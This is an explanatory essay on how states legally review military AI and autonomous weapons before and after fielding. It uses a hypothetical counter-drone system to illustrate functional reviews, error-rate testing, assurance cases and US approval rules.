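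Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must apply the Martens clause as a separate test. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations no treaty covers. If it is a separate rule, it could severely restrict machines that choose human targets. Buchan thinks state practice does not support reading it as a separate rule, and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a 2015 meeting on autonomous weapons that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Dutch procedure allows for considerations of humanity and ethics, though not necessarily under those names.

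### Can the force use it lawfully, and under which limits?

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. With an ordinary weapon, they generally leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, because those principles depend on the facts of each attack. Buchan imagines a soldier who fires into a wood because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence has warned her of an ambush from that wood. A reviewer assessing her rifle years earlier could not have known which situation she would face.

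That division of labour depends on a person choosing the target. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland compare a heavy machine gun fired by a soldier with the same gun on a machine that defends itself. A reviewer can presume that the soldier will follow the law on surrendering or wounded enemies, but has to examine those rules in detail for the autonomous gun because its software will make the judgements a soldier would otherwise make.

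Colonel Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, turned this idea into a method in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). He adds a "functional review" to the traditional steps. The reviewers identify each targeting function that the software performs, the rule that governs it and the standard it must meet. They then obtain performance data, test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and decide how much human control it needs and which people are responsible. (The next section explains how they turn a rule into a test.)

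For Hedgerow's automatic mode, a functional review might produce the following:

| What the software does | Rule | Difficulty | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats an object labelled "drone" as a target | Distinction | A farmer's drone gets the same label as an enemy one | Use only during an attack, in a zone closed to civilian aircraft and drones |
| Fires without weighing the harm on the ground | Proportionality | It cannot compare falling debris with the value of stopping a drone | End the zone at least 380 metres short of the nearest house |
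| Fires as soon as it can | Precautions | It does not wait for a safer moment | The commander approves 20 minutes at a time, and an operator can stop it |

These conditions reduce the legal risk without removing it. A farmer's drone that strays into a closed zone remains a civilian object, and Hedgerow would fire at it. The commander could much more easily defend switching on automatic mode if the base had warned local farmers and forty armed drones were approaching.

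A review may also have to consider human rights law, which Goussac and Liivoja note may apply when a force uses a system below the threshold of armed conflict. Belgian and British reviewers consider it, but American ones usually don't. Hedgerow will mostly guard a base in peacetime, when a drone over the fence is more likely to belong to a hobbyist than an enemy, so a cautious reviewer would forbid automatic mode in peacetime.

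### Three outcomes

A review can find a weapon unlawful, lawful, or lawful with conditions of use. Sanders and Copeland describe an armed drone that can recognise a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would approve it with a restriction on its use in smoke or cloud. Hedgerow's reviewers could give each mode its own finding, with fewer conditions for normal mode than for automatic mode. They might prohibit using either mode in snow until the testers have results for it.

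Approvals often come with conditions. As of 2017, the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without them. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service of objections early so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else, so a count of formal rejections may understate how often reviewers object.

A finding has different force in different countries. Boulanin and Verbruggen collected these arrangements in 2017, and some may have changed:

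| Country | Who conducts the review | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six-member commission that includes a doctor | Advisory, but usually followed |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding by default, though superiors may overrule it |
| Netherlands | Working group and commission, which advise the minister | The minister's decision binds the armed forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding, with no appeal |
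| Norway | Committee under the chief of defence | Advisory, but carries significant weight |
| Sweden | Delegation independent of the government | Advisory, and the requesting authority can appeal |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in the service that buys the weapon | Legal opinion, to which the lawyer alone cannot attach conditions |

The United Kingdom assigns legal reviews to three military lawyers, one from each service, who work outside the services' chains of command. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the product enters service. In an emergency they can give advice orally and write it up later. The lead lawyer lists the evidence in footnotes and sends a draft to the procurement team to check the technical facts. A second lawyer must also sign the review. For Hedgerow, the footnotes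 would let a later reviewer see whether the lawyers had relied on the 300 summer trials or on better evidence.

### Must lawyers review decision-support software?

Hedgerow needs a review because it fires interceptors. A program that only recommends targets may or may not need one, depending on how a state defines a weapon. A US Army regulation from 1979, which Boulanin and Verbruggen still cited in 2017, limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". American policy does not require separate reviews of methods of warfare, and Buchan writes that the United States does not review means of warfare more generally. On such a narrow reading, software that ranks buildings for attack falls outside the review because it does not directly injure anyone.

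There are good arguments for reading the duty narrowly. Article 36 is limited to weapons, means and methods of warfare, and does not cover everything that helps a commander decide. If a person chooses the target, the law already requires that person to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, with a legal adviser available to help. The adviser can see the facts of the attack, which a reviewer of the software cannot. Reviewers' time is also scarce. Sweden's delegation handles two or three weapons a year, and would have less time for them if it had to examine every map and database that might inform an attack.

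Buchan answers by looking at how the software affects an attack. He discusses three Israeli systems used in Gaza. According to the press and human rights reports he cites, Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as military targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Officers make the final decisions, but Buchan classes all three as means of warfare because they help identify whom or what to attack. He would exclude software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate. The British policy also requires legal review of "software used for processing target data".

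The functional approach largely avoids the argument over labels. Copeland proposed it for autonomous weapons, and Goussac and Liivoja extended it to other military AI in 2025. In their version, reviewers ask whether international law regulates any function of the system and, if so, whether the system can comply. The best reason to prefer this approach is that a wrong recommendation can lead to the same deaths as a wrong launch. Common Article 1 also supports it, at least for states that accept Goussac and Liivoja's interpretation, because the article is not limited to weapons. Norway had gone some way towards this approach by 2017, when its rules required a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning.

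Suppose a company sells Hedgerow's classifier separately, as an app that shows labels to the crew of an ordinary anti-aircraft gun. The narrow reading requires a review of the gun but not the app, even though a wrong label could lead the crew to shoot down the same light aircraft. Buchan, the British ministry and the functional approach would all include the app in the review. Their position is stronger for software that identifies or proposes targets, because the legal adviser beside the gun cannot discover that the classifier fails at dusk.

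Taken literally, however, the functional approach would send even a translation program used to question prisoners to the weapons lawyers, because the program performs a function that the law regulates. The British non-review is a sensible filter, in which a lawyer spends an hour deciding whether the program needs a full review and records the reason.

Treaty negotiators may not settle the question soon. An analyst quoted in *'A moral red line'?*, an AFP report by Rabechault and Zamora, called the agenda for the November 2026 Geneva conference "very narrow" because it left out much of the military use of AI, particularly target generation.

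### What AI changes

Dutch reviewers do not usually consider a weapon's reliability, because procurement staff already test it to protect their own troops. That makes sense for a shell, because one that fails to go off is mainly a problem for the troops firing it. But if Hedgerow's classifier is unreliable, the system may fire at a civilian aircraft, so its reliability is part of the legal question.

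Good test results may not be enough to show that a system complies with the law. Buchan points out that a system can distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests without anyone being able to explain why, so its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Hedgerow, for example, might have passed its 300 trials by associating drones with the grey sky behind them. Buchan would require the technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they couldn't, the reviewers might limit it to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, or forbid it if those limits weren't enough.

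Few engineers could fully explain a modern classifier, so a reviewer who applied this standard strictly might never approve one for automatic use. Extensive tests in the expected conditions, with tight limits on where the system may operate, seem a more practical basis for approval than a complete explanation.

AI also has many more military uses than a missile does, from intelligence to command, and different law may apply to each. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that reviewers should identify the conditions for lawful use instead of giving one verdict on the design. Companies often deliver AI as a service and keep updating it, so a review done on a single date may soon describe software no longer in use.

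The developer often holds the evidence reviewers need, but the state still bears the legal duty. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and reviewers' lack of technical expertise as obstacles to getting that evidence. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient, and they can ask the producer to run tests they specify or send the work to a scientific institute. A buyer of Hedgerow would benefit from writing access to the test data into the contract while it still has bargaining power. The 10-day limit in Hegseth's counter-drone memo starts only when reviewers have the information they need, so a slow supplier could delay the start for months.

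### Guidance for commanders

Buchan sees the review as the start of an exchange between lawyers and commanders. His example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when travelling fast over rough ground in a storm. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in suitable conditions. For Where's Daddy?, he thinks the reviewers must warn commanders that attacks on homes create a clear risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon.

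This makes the review more useful, because otherwise a commander may receive an approved system without learning which weaknesses worried the lawyers. It also helps to protect the commander from prosecution and the state from responsibility for breaches. But a warning is weaker than a restriction, and a reviewer with doubts might be tempted to pass them on only as advice. Hedgerow's commander can follow an instruction to keep automatic mode off while the airstrip is open, but an instruction to "consider the risk to civilian aircraft" would require the commander to make a difficult judgement while forty drones approach.

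Cyber operations offer another model, in which lawyers conduct the review close to the operation. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, and Vestner and Borgesano think this could work for AI too. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can replace a formal review. This model is attractive where front-line units alter their drones from week to week. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes that pace as straining American review policy.

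Buchan accepts that commanders may conduct reviews but doubts that they can review complex AI well, since they may have no engineers to consult and may know little about human rights law. Sanders and Copeland suggest that a lawyer in the field could assess small operational changes by building on the original review, while the government's central reviewers handle larger ones, such as the addition of machine learning. Hedgerow's legal adviser could then approve a smaller firing zone the same afternoon but would send a retrained classifier back to the central reviewers.

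Goussac and Liivoja warn against expecting reviews to settle questions that existing law leaves open. Reviewers can find out whether Hedgerow's operator has time to stop a launch, but states have not agreed on how much human involvement the law should require. Two governments could therefore both read the law correctly and still approve the same automatic mode with different levels of human control.

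## How does test evidence become a legal finding before fielding?

A lawyer reviewing Hedgerow must decide whether a force using it can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. Engineers can supply error rates and response times, but a low error rate alone does not establish that using the system is lawful. Lawyers and engineers therefore need to agree, preferably before the trials, on what each legal rule requires of a particular function and how to measure that in a test.

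### From a rule to a condition

They can set out that agreement as a chain that runs from the legal rule to a limit on use. Here it is for two rules, with invented results:

| Legal rule | System function | Measurable requirement | Test | Result | Remaining doubt | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | In automatic mode, treats any object it labels "drone" as a target | Labels at most 1 crewed aircraft in 100 as a drone, with 95% confidence | 300 objects in summer, 60 of them crewed aircraft | No errors | True rate for crewed aircraft could be about 5%; no results for snow | No automatic mode in snow or while the airstrip is open |
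| Precautions | Lets an operator stop a wrong launch | Operator stops it within 10 seconds in at least 95% of cases, with 95% confidence | 59 drills with a frozen camera picture, spread over every shift | All 59 in time | Crews knew that drills were under way; other faults may be harder to notice | Operator has no other duties; permission lapses after 20 minutes |

The lawyer supplies the rule, and the engineers identify where the software takes over part of a judgement that a person is expected to make under that rule. Together they write the requirement, in which they must specify the error that matters. "Correct 99 per cent of the time" would be a poor requirement for Hedgerow, because an overall score counts firing at a gull, which wastes an interceptor, the same as firing at a light aircraft, which may kill its pilot.

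The 300 faultless trials do not settle whether Hedgerow meets the requirement for distinction, because only 60 of the objects were crewed aircraft, and 60 faultless trials are consistent with a true error rate of about 5 per cent. The force can run 240 more trials with crewed aircraft or accept a condition that keeps Hedgerow away from them. Here the lawyer bars automatic mode while the airstrip is open. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because an aircraft from elsewhere could still stray into the zone.

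This row covers only part of the principle of distinction. Hedgerow would fire at the farmer's drone even after labelling it correctly, so that case needs its own row, ending in a condition such as closing the airspace and warning the farmers.

The relevant precautionary duty is to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. Hedgerow passes, but every drill used the same fault. The lawyer therefore requires the operator to be rested and have no other tasks, which should make any fault easier to catch.

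The lawyer would then find that the force may lawfully use automatic mode to defend this base, subject to the conditions in the last column. Keeping the table with the finding lets a later reviewer see which doubt each condition addresses. For example, if somebody runs the missing 240 trials without an error, the reviewer has a reason to reconsider the rule about the airstrip.

A common test method would make products easier to compare. In March 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it had standardised how the military tests and evaluates counter-drone systems, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. A lawyer would still need extra trials for any feature specific to one base, such as an airstrip next to the fence.

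### Who chooses the number?

The law did not require Hedgerow's team to choose 1 in 100. Neither Article 36 nor the rules on distinction and precautions set an error rate, and American policy doesn't either. The Department of Defense requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and testing to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not specify them.

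International statements are even vaguer. More than 50 states have endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which calls for rigorous testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) observe in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to govern military AI commonly acknowledge its technical side, but details on how to implement any rules are "consistently missing".

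Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, and a good place to start is how often the error could occur in practice. Suppose Hedgerow mislabels 1 light aircraft in 100. If the base left automatic mode on permanently and 50 light aircraft came within range each week, Hedgerow would fire at one about every two weeks. If the commander allowed the mode for 20 minutes a month, and on average one light aircraft came within range in that time, Hedgerow would fire at one about every eight years. It makes sense to choose the threshold and the conditions of use together, because an error rate that is intolerable under some conditions could be defensible under others.

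The team might also compare Hedgerow with the people it would replace. If an unaided crew mistakes 2 aircraft in 100 for drones, Hedgerow's rate of 1 in 100 looks like an improvement, but its errors are more likely to happen at the same time. Every copy has the same weaknesses, while different crews tend to make different mistakes, so fog that causes one copy to misidentify aircraft could cause the same error at twenty bases on the same morning.

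There is a reasonable case for keeping numbers out of the law. What counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances and the equipment available, and a force that had met an official figure might see no reason to do better. But without an official figure, the choice of threshold can fall to a project office with a delivery date to meet. Before the trials, the office should record who chose the threshold, on what grounds, and what alternatives they rejected. If testers see one error in 60 aircraft and the office then settles on a limit of 8 per cent, Hedgerow will pass only because the office fitted the standard to the result.

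### What a run of faultless trials can prove

The calculation used earlier for Hedgerow's 300 range trials works for any number of trials. If *n* independent, representative trials produce no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true error rate *p* is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials that is 1 per cent. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. A counter-drone team that flew 20 trials a day would need about 150 days for the 2,995 and more than four years for the 29,956.

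Such a test can also fail good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than a requirement of 1 in 1,000, would complete 2,995 trials without an error only 74 per cent of the time. After a single error, the testers would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. They should decide beforehand whether to continue after an error, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually pass a system that should have failed.

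Simulated trials are much quicker, but they bound only the error rate in the simulator.

### When half the alarms are wrong

A low error rate can mislead in another way when real targets are rare. Suppose Hedgerow's radar follows 1,000 tracks, each the record of one moving object, and 20 of them are hostile drones. Hedgerow raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and, wrongly, for 2 per cent of the harmless ones. (Even a classifier that never mislabels anything could do this, because some of the harmless objects are drones.)

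Hedgerow raises 19 correct alarms and misses one hostile drone. Of the 980 harmless tracks, 2 per cent set off an alarm, which adds 19.6 false alarms on average. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

19 / (19 + 19.6) = 0.49

or about 49 per cent. In automatic mode, roughly half of Hedgerow's launches would be at something harmless. The share depends heavily on how many of the tracks are hostile:

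| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |

This gives the lawyer a solid reason to confine automatic mode to mass attacks. On a quiet day, with one hostile drone among 1,000 tracks, more than 95 per cent of the alarms would be false. But the number of false alarms barely falls as the attack grows. Their share of all alarms falls mainly because there are more hostile drones to hit, and the 16 harmless objects would still be targeted.

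For 95 per cent of its alarms to be correct when 20 tracks are hostile and 980 are harmless, Hedgerow could raise only one false alarm, a rate of about 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks. Showing that it had reached this rate would take some 2,995 trials with harmless objects without a false alarm. A lawyer who sees only "95 per cent detection, 2 per cent false alarms" would not know how far the system was from meeting this requirement. The test report should therefore also give the share of alarms likely to be correct in the conditions in which the force plans to use the system.

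### Enemies and updates

The 3/*n* rule bounds the average error rate over the mix of conditions in the trials, and an enemy can change that mix. Suppose Hedgerow fails 60 per cent of the time in one unusual condition, which makes up 0.5 per cent of ordinary operation, and never fails otherwise. Its average error rate is 0.3 per cent, and it would pass 300 representative trials without an error about 41 per cent of the time. If it passed, the testers would correctly report a bound of 1 per cent. An enemy who discovered the condition and could create it at will could make Hedgerow fail 60 per cent of the time.

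More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound on the average but would not protect against that enemy. The red team's findings therefore need their own rows in the chain. One requirement might be that a team with a stated level of access and 30 days to try finds no way to make Hedgerow fire at a crewed aircraft. Lawyers can use that result as evidence, but they cannot derive an error rate from it.

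Updates cause a different problem because trials are evidence only about the version tested. Suppose the developers retrain Hedgerow every month, and each of twelve versions passes 250 trials. The combined 3,000 trials support a claimed failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 only for the average of the twelve versions. For the version in service, its own 250 trials support a bound of about 1.2 per cent. Earlier trials still count if engineers can show that an update left the classifier untouched and changed only, say, the colour of a warning light. It is very hard to show that they still count after the classifier has been retrained.

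### Can anyone score proportionality?

An aircraft either is or is not a drone, so testers can mark Hedgerow's answer right or wrong. They cannot mark a proportionality judgment this way, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may change within the hour. They also cannot mark it by the outcome, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, and an attack that by luck hurts nobody may still have been unlawful.

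Testers can check whether debris from Hedgerow's interceptors stays within 150 metres and whether a program accurately estimates the number of people nearby. These facts bear on whether the harm would be excessive, but testers cannot measure excessiveness itself. If ten experienced lawyers split six to four over a strike, a test that treats the majority's view as correct will mark a machine wrong for agreeing with the other four.

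Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, agrees that a simple accuracy score is not enough but thinks testers can examine the reasoning. He proposes benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for particular kinds of operation. In his example, a generative AI system recommends striking a command post in a building near a school or clinic. The benchmark would check whether the system suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives, and whether it advises against the strike when the harm would be excessive. Red teams would separately try to trick systems into breaking the law, and testing would continue after fielding.

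Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that makes such benchmarks, and discloses this. He supports his case with two of the company's own projects: FORTRESS, which concerns the trade-off between helping with legitimate tasks and refusing prohibited ones, and the foreign-policy benchmark built with CSIS, described earlier. His interest does not make him wrong, but the CSIS work supports his case less than he suggests. It measured how readily models recommended escalation, and the forcefulness of a response does not determine whether it is lawful.

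The main argument against legal benchmarks is that this judgement belongs to a commander, who knows the plan and is responsible for the result. The ICRC (2026) reads international humanitarian law as requiring "context-specific human assessments", which a test months earlier can't provide. Even the new American targeting doctrine, which anticipates more autonomy, warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". According to NDTV, the doctrine calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

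Callahan's proposal conflicts only partly with this view, because he leaves the decision about the strike to a human commander and uses the benchmark to test the software's advice. The disagreement is mostly about how a commander would use the score. An officer who knows that the software "scored 94 per cent on proportionality" may be less inclined to question it. The Patriot crews' trust in their software in 2003 suggests that this worry is realistic, though nobody seems to have tested whether a benchmark score produces similar trust.

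Legal benchmarks seem most useful for ruling systems out. A panel of lawyers could write a few hundred cases and keep those on which nearly all of them agree, such as a proposed strike that would destroy an occupied hospital to silence one radio. A system that recommends such strikes is unfit to advise anyone, but passing shows only that a system avoids obvious mistakes. For the disputed cases, testers could report how the system's answers compare with the spread of the lawyers' opinions, without calling any answer correct.

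The people who write the cases should be independent of the companies that sell the systems or the tests. They could start with a field manual from UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with questions about legal compliance for each.

For Hedgerow, the tests indicate how large a risk automatic mode is likely to pose to the town, but the commander still has to judge whether an expected attack justifies that risk.

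### Assurance cases

Hedgerow now has trials, drills, red-team reports and several rows of conditions, and a decision-maker needs to see how they fit together. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with one claim, such as "Automatic mode is acceptable for defending this base against mass drone attacks while the airstrip is closed". Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and continue until each rests on evidence or an openly stated assumption.

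One of Hedgerow's smaller claims might be that interceptors will not fall on the town. It rests on the map, tests of the stop command and the assumption that debris scatters no more than 150 metres. If a later trial finds debris at 200 metres, anyone can follow the argument from that assumption to the claim and see that the zone must shrink by 50 metres. That connection would be easy to miss in a folder of separate test reports.

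The weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An assurance case for Hedgerow should therefore include the strongest reasons for doubting each claim, and somebody outside the project should look for flaws in the argument.

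The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets out Britain's rules for military AI, which rely partly on safety cases. It is meant to assure Parliament, the public, and the ministry's own leaders and staff that the armed forces are adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, projects must ensure that an AI system performs reliably within its "operational design domain", which is close to the operating envelope described in earlier sections. Projects must also add AI-specific risks to the wider safety case, and suppliers must provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from.

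These risks are easier to include in a safety case than to measure. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned that AI may create risks that are "difficult to quantify" in such a case. In conventional software, engineers can break a requirement into smaller ones and verify each in the code, but this is much harder with AI. The only solution the authority could prescribe so far was "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. For example, Hedgerow's separate monitor blocks launches towards the town whatever the classifier reports.

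Others have found the directive hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a short summary of a research paper, mentions eight areas of difficulty, including evidence management and interaction between people and AI. According to the summary, the paper concludes that JSP 936 provides a foundation, but the ministry needs better methods, guidance and skills to build on it.

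### What reviewers have told one another

Lawyers in different countries all have to turn test results into legal findings, and the Australian government has brought some of them together to compare methods. The first meeting was in Sydney in March 2023. The second, in April 2024, included experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Renato Wolf, Lauren Sanders and colleagues wrote the report, and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) reproduces its introduction in *Weapons*.

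Government experts described their national practices on the first day. The discussions then covered several weak points in the chain above, including how to involve specialists from other disciplines, what part industry should play, how to define key terms and how much information states should share. Participants also discussed the difference between treating a legal review as a process and treating it as an outcome. If the review is a process, Hedgerow's lawyer helps write the requirements before the trials, whereas a lawyer who only delivers an outcome may discover after the trials that nobody tested enough light aircraft.

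At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts again presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and participants discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics could support reviews. The meetings are informative about the countries willing to talk, but these are probably among the more diligent. Wolf and colleagues themselves called the practice of conducting reviews "far from universal".

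Six of the specialists involved in this work, including Copeland, Goussac and Liivoja, have been writing a guide called *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja described it as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have been published yet.

States that conduct legal reviews generally treat them as one source of advice alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a finding that the normal use of a system would be unlawful should override all the other advice, but that a finding that it would be lawful should not guarantee approval, because a decision-maker may still reject the system for other reasons. They also want states to plan where legal reviews fit into accelerated purchasing. Otherwise, a project might buy and update a system several times before lawyers have assessed the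 first version.

### The American approval gate

In the United States, some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review by Department of Defense officials as well as a legal review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers and other staff supports these officials.

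At the earlier gate, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans. They verify that the weapon would allow appropriate human judgement, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the later gate, the project must have evidence, and the officials verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes, and that lawyers have completed the full legal review.

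The project must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement is sensible, but each correction may invalidate some of the trials that justified the approval.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
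- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

The department's purchasing rules are supposed to make projects document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. The exemption depends on how the force intends to use the weapon. Hedgerow would no longer be exempt if the base adapted it to fire at the people who launch the drones.

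Hedgerow could also lose the exemption because of a test result. If the designers had accepted the result of the first drill, in which the crew took 13 seconds to stop a launch that could happen after 10, they would have had trouble arguing that the operator really supervised the weapon. The drill is therefore evidence about which officials must approve Hedgerow as well as about its safety.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any official who conducts it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver applies only to the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive require testing and a legal review, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through both.

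The exemptions and the waiver make it hard to tell how much the review restricts fielding, especially as the Pentagon will not discuss particular weapons. Breaking Defense examined an official statement indicating that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review, and concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

### Borrowed evidence

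Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems requires officials to use existing documents when another service or agency has already cleared a configuration, use or test result, to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, ExecutiveGov reported. Officials are also to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates "low or manageable risk", according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

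Much of this is reasonable. If one base has already flown 300 trials with Hedgerow, a second base with the same weather, software and surroundings would gain little by repeating them, and a time limit on approval is itself a condition of use. But the announcement does not define "manageable", so whoever grants the approval is again choosing a threshold and should record the reasons for it.

Two bases can face the same threat but different risks. The same type of enemy drone might approach a desert base with nobody living nearby and a base beside a town and an airstrip. Trials at the desert base would show a good deal about how well Hedgerow detects the drone, but almost nothing about how often it mistakes a light aircraft for one. A lawyer who reuses the results should go through the chain row by row and keep only the evidence whose conditions match those at the new base.

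The memo also requires the armed services to share their completed legal reviews, which could help with this if they list the evidence used and the reviewers' doubts. Under the corrected version of 5 November, the reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser. Vincent reported that this version also removes a sentence about which lawyer would help coordinate "a fielding review". The Pentagon had not explained the change, but Directive 3000.09 still requires the legal review.

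## What must be checked again after fielding?

An approval rests on tests of one version of a system, in certain conditions and under certain orders. Any of these can change once the system is in service, and the force then has to decide which evidence still applies. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and mostly pointless. For example, if engineers fit Hedgerow with a new camera, testers can keep their measurement of how fast the launcher locks, but they need to run new trials of the classifier.

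### Events that reopen an approval

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 lists some of these events. Department of Defense officials must repeat the senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the ones they approved. Hedgerow is exempt from this review. Even for exempt weapons, though, the armed services must test changes made after a weapon's first operational trials and watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

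A fuller list for Hedgerow would add new sensors and accidents:

| Event | Example | What testers repeat | What lawyers reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developers retrain the classifier | Regression tests, trials with crewed aircraft, the red team's earlier attacks | Whether the evidence on distinction applies to this version |
| New data | Staff load a new map of the town | Checks of the map against a recent survey | Whether the firing zone still protects the town |
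| New sensor | Engineers add a thermal camera | Classifier trials by day, at night and in bad weather; a drill in which the camera fails | Whether an operator can still recognise a civilian object on the screen |
| New theatre | The force moves Hedgerow to a port abroad | Trials in local weather and air traffic | Which treaties apply there, and how many civilians are at risk |
| New target type | A commander wants to attack the people who launch the drones | Full trials, including the weapon's effects on people | Whether the force may use the weapon against people at all |
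| New mode of use | One operator supervises three bases | Crew simulations and fail-safe drills with the heavier workload | Whether the operator can still call off a wrong launch |
| Adversary's adaptation | The enemy fields drones unlike those in the trials | A red-team exercise with a new threat model | Whether the crew can still tell enemy drones from civilian ones |
| Incident | An interceptor hits a farmer's drone | A reconstruction from the logs, then trials of the same situation | Whether somebody broke a condition of use or the condition was too weak |

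The force decides when to install a new model, but nobody is required to tell it when a flying school opens at the airstrip. In the earlier example, one light aircraft a month came within range while automatic mode was on, and Hedgerow would fire at one about every eight years. If the flying school raises the number to five a month, Hedgerow would fire at one about every 20 months, even with the same software.

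The way a crew uses the system can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A short-staffed crew might start switching on automatic mode during meal breaks. The software and the threat would be the same, but the lawyers approved that mode only for mass attacks.

### Software that changes faster than its tests

Testers need 299 trials without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a retrained classifier mislabels no more than 1 crewed aircraft in 100. At 20 trials a day that takes 15 days, and a 10-day legal review brings the total to 25. If the developers retrain Hedgerow every month, each version is nearly a month old when it enters service, and weekly retraining would produce three newer versions before the first is cleared.

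A full review of every change gives the strongest evidence, but it gives developers a reason to batch changes or leave known faults unfixed. A full review makes most sense for a new sensor, target type or mode of use, where much of the old evidence no longer applies.

A force can instead approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers can submit a plan for future updates and then carry it out without a new application each time. Hedgerow's plan might let developers retrain the classifier for a year, as long as the sensors, targets and modes stay the same and every version passes the same trials. The lawyer would review the plan once and receive the results for each version.

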